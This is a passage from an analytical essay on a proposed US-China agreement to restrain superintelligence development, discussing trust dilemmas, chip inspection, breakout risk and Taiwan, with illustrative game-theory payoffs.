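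But the laboratory would reassure both countries only while it remained the best. *5 Plan A Scenarios* warns that participants in a single shared project would be tempted to smuggle out its discoveries, and that physical control of the site would be very valuable. A country hosting the laboratory could seize it.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, propose that the United States and China agree not to build superintelligence and check each other's compliance. They argue that anyone who thinks superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage should also expect a race to build it to risk war, loss of control over the AI, and the end of liberal democracy in the winning country. If so, each country would prefer mutual restraint to a race, and would race only because it expected the other to. They call this a trust dilemma.

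Suppose, for illustration, that mutual restraint is worth 4 to each country, winning alone 3, both racing 2, and being left behind 0. A country should hold back if it is more than two-thirds confident that its rival will too. If winning alone is worth 5 instead, it should race whatever its rival does. Much of the disagreement with Aschenbrenner is therefore about how much winning is worth.

Two proposals from RAND researchers would require much less. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many uneven steps, so that neither country ever gets a sudden chance to dominate. Besides the promises not to attack each other's AI, he wants the United States to show restraint in using new AI capabilities, gather better intelligence on Chinese progress, keep investing to avoid falling behind, and prepare its society for AI-enabled attacks. Under Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy, the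 United States would protect American AI and develop defences against new Chinese weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it. This strategy requires no agreement with China.

The theory supports Mazarr's strategy if he is right that the shift in power will be slow, because ordinary yearly bargaining can then keep the peace. But the strategy does not limit how far the American lead can grow, so if the shift is fast, Beijing would have only promises to rely on.

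### Where is Taiwan?

Taiwan hardly appears in these proposals. Astral Codex Ten names it once, as the home of TSMC. Goldstein and Salib, Mazarr, and RAND's summary of AGI Rideout do not mention it. Katzke and Futerman leave it out of their executive summary, although they list chip plants among the targets a frightened rival might attack. RealClearWire's opinion article *The AI Deal of the Century* (2025) warns that a new Cold War would make invading the island more enticing, and recommends a deal to prevent superintelligence.

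Plan A would have to address Taiwan even if Washington and Beijing wanted to avoid the subject, because it depends on inspecting the factories that make advanced chips, and the most important ones are in Taiwan. Astral Codex Ten expects inspection to be easy because the factories are all in the United States, China or "client states kept on very short leashes". But if Chinese inspectors came under an agreement with Taipei, Beijing would be treating Taiwan's government as the authority there. If they came without one, Taipei would be letting Chinese officials treat the island as their own territory.

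The two sides could probably get around this. The International Atomic Energy Agency stopped recognising Taipei's government in 1971, but its inspectors still check nuclear material on the island under an arrangement that involves the United States. The agency calls its relations with Taiwan non-governmental. Inspectors from a neutral body could visit TSMC on similar terms.

A Taiwan clause could also protect the AI agreement from a crisis in the strait. Russia suspended New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, in 2023 because of the war in Ukraine, which the treaty did not cover. Under Plan A the danger would be greater, because each government could disable much of the other's economy. If Chinese ships began stopping freighters, an American president might threaten to do so. China could make the same threat over an American arms sale to Taiwan. A clause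 in which both governments promised not to use the AI agreement as leverage over Taiwan would help a little, and a status-quo guarantee would help more by making a crisis less likely.

Adding Taiwan could also make the talks fail. Any limit on arms sales would involve Congress and the Six Assurances, and every dispute over wording would delay the inspection of data centres. Taiwan's government would have good reason to fear that its interests were being traded away for a deal. Chadefaux counts the first partition of Poland, in 1772, as a successful bargain over power because it let Austria keep pace with Russia, but it did so by taking land from Poland.

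The clause might also not last. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, cites the AI Futures Project's own estimate of a roughly 48 percent chance that Plan A would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. If that risk were constant, it would be about 6 percent a year, or 23 percent over one presidential term. A promise about Taiwan that lapsed with the AI agreement would be no safer than the agreement itself. The two governments would do better to sign the promise separately, so that a dispute over chips did not also end the commitment not to use force.

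### Could either side break out?

Aschenbrenner's main objection to an early treaty is that "breakout" would be too easy. American and Soviet arms control in the 1980s was stable, he argues, because each country kept thousands of warheads, so a few hundred secret ones would have changed little. If both had disarmed almost completely, a crash programme could have given one of them overwhelming power. He thinks an AI treaty would resemble the second case, because a lead of a few months might be decisive. A government that feared AI enough to sign would also understand how much it could gain by cheating. He lists the Washington Naval Treaty among the agreements that made matters worse.

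The AI Futures Project tries to answer this by making breakout slow. It estimates that investigators could find 98.5 percent of existing chips from customer records and the size of the data centres. In a discussion under *Introduction For and Reactions to Plan A*, one of its members estimated that a covert project would have about a thirtieth of the computing power that leading laboratories had before the deal, and about a 10 percent chance of secretly matching top human experts before 2040.

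That estimate depends on how quickly algorithms improve. If researchers tripled the efficiency of training every year, a project with a thirtieth of the computing power could match the old frontier in about three years. That would still be well short of superintelligence, but Plan A also requires laboratories to publish their methods, which would help a covert project. Astral Codex Ten accepts that verification will eventually fail as the necessary hardware gets smaller, so it says the deal should achieve its aims within a decade or two.

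Aschenbrenner's objection applies at least as strongly to his own offer. A dominant United States could break a promise of noninterference without secretly building anything, since it would already have the weapons.

### Would anyone know, and what would they do?

Equipment for monitoring data centres does not exist yet, though Astral Codex Ten expects it to take only one or two years to develop. Even with perfect monitoring, the two sides could dispute whether a project was civilian or military. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would look clearly different from civilian AI and would be separate from the wider economy, the conditions under which inspection has worked before. Goldstein and Salib expect the most powerful models to be civilian and military at once, which better describes today's frontier models. Inspectors could count chips fairly reliably but would struggle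 to tell a drug-discovery model from the start of a weapons programme.

A critique called *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* adds that Plan A has no procedure for settling such arguments. In the scenario, a Chinese company finds a way for AI to learn on the job, American regulators want to ban it, and the two presidents bargain and threaten until they agree. The critique contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where radar can detect incoming missiles. It says that nothing comparable can detect a dangerous AI project, and that a panel of quarrelling experts would be a poor substitute. One of the scenario's authors replies that muddling through case by case would still be better than the present race, and invites critics to suggest a better procedure. That is a fair reply, but two governments that could each switch off the other's economy would probably want a procedure in place before they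 signed.

A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog raises a different worry, that China could gain by signing and cheating even if its secret project never succeeded, because the agreement would slow the Americans. This partly just describes why China would sign. It becomes a real objection if China's large, visible projects could escape the limits too, but inspectors are most likely to catch those.

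### Giving up leverage

If Washington expects its lead to grow, it might get better terms by waiting. An early deal would also remove the pressure meant to make China negotiate. Commentators quoted in *Introduction For and Reactions to Plan A* doubt that any early terms would suit both countries, because the United States would insist on keeping its lead and China would refuse to accept that.

But better terms are worth little if China does not believe them. The lead that lets Washington ask for more also makes its promises less credible, so some of the extra leverage would be wasted. Kokotajlo compares Plan A to the nuclear treaties, in which the leading power restrained itself to get a deal. Some Chinese officials may dislike the comparison. *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026) reports that a counterpart in Beijing replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union,"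 when its American author mentioned Soviet-American nuclear cooperation.

Kokotajlo has also changed his mind about the order of events. He told Lawfare in August that the United States should probably regulate its own AI companies first, because Beijing would be more likely to join a system that already existed. Race advocates would call this conceding before the negotiation starts. He answers, in the interview with Rodriguez and Cox, that Chinese progress depends so heavily on American progress that slowing American companies also slows Chinese ones.

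### Would an early concession invite an attack?

China's chances in a war over Taiwan would be at their best before an American breakthrough. According to USCC's *Chapter 11* (2025), a report by a commission that advises Congress on China, new landing ships and mobile piers have already improved China's ability to blockade or invade the island with little warning. If Washington then ended arms deliveries to Taiwan or announced that it would not fight for the island, it would improve China's chances further.

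Such a concession could even make the AI deal harder to reach. If it raised China's present chance of winning in the worked example from 50 to 60 percent, fighting now would be worth 5 to China instead of 4. To keep the peace, limits on American AI would have to leave China with a 54 percent chance of winning next year, instead of 43 percent. After giving up part of Taiwan's defence, Washington would also have to give up more of its AI lead.

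The danger depends on how patient Beijing is, and specialists disagree about that. Brookings (2026) compared five papers on Taiwan policy and found that all the authors considered China determined to unify with the island. Some expected it to wear Taiwan down gradually, while others thought it was preparing to use force. Beijing might take an early concession as a reason to wait if it is patient, or as an opportunity if it is not.

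The best reply is to offer early only what would not change the military balance, such as a promise not to recognise Taiwan. But that promise may not impress Beijing much. Another Brookings (2026) paper observes that American officials and experts increasingly describe Taiwan's separation from China as vital to American power, which suggests that Washington wants the separation to last, whatever its official policy. Washington would have to stop talking that way for Beijing to give the promise much weight.

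### When would both sides sign?

Suppose winning the AI race is worth 100, a tie 50 and losing 0, and that racing subtracts 20 from each country's payoff because of the risk of war and of losing control of AI. These numbers are invented to show how the chance of a deal changes with the size of the lead.

| American chance of winning | Value of racing to the US | Value of racing to China | Who would accept a tie |
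|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 30 | 30 | Both |
| 65 percent | 45 | 15 | Both |
| 85 percent | 65 | −5 | Only China |

Washington accepts a tie only if it thinks its chance of winning is below 70 percent. If racing were more dangerous and took 40 off each country's payoff, that limit would rise to 90 percent, so American fear of AI could raise the odds of a deal more than Chinese weakness would. Both governments might also be too confident. Under the 70 percent limit, both would refuse a tie if each thought it had a 75 percent chance of winning.

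*Is it Actually a Deal?* suggests that China may already be that confident, because it leads the world in batteries, drones, industrial robots and many other technologies and trails in AI by only about eight months. One of the scenario's authors replies that if China really were catching up, Washington would be keener on a deal, since the country falling behind usually wants one more. The project's members put the chance of Plan A or something like it at between 5 and 20 percent.

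While the AI race is undecided, Beijing can enforce an agreement fairly well, because it can resume its own AI programme, sabotage American data centres or threaten a war over Taiwan that Washington might lose. But the agreement would require Washington to give up its lead, and it has little reason to do that as long as it expects to win. After winning, Washington could promise Beijing safety, medicines and an unchanged Taiwan while giving up little, and it might want to, if only to prevent a desperate attack. By then, Beijing would have few ways to make Washington keep the promise, apart from its nuclear weapons if they still worked.
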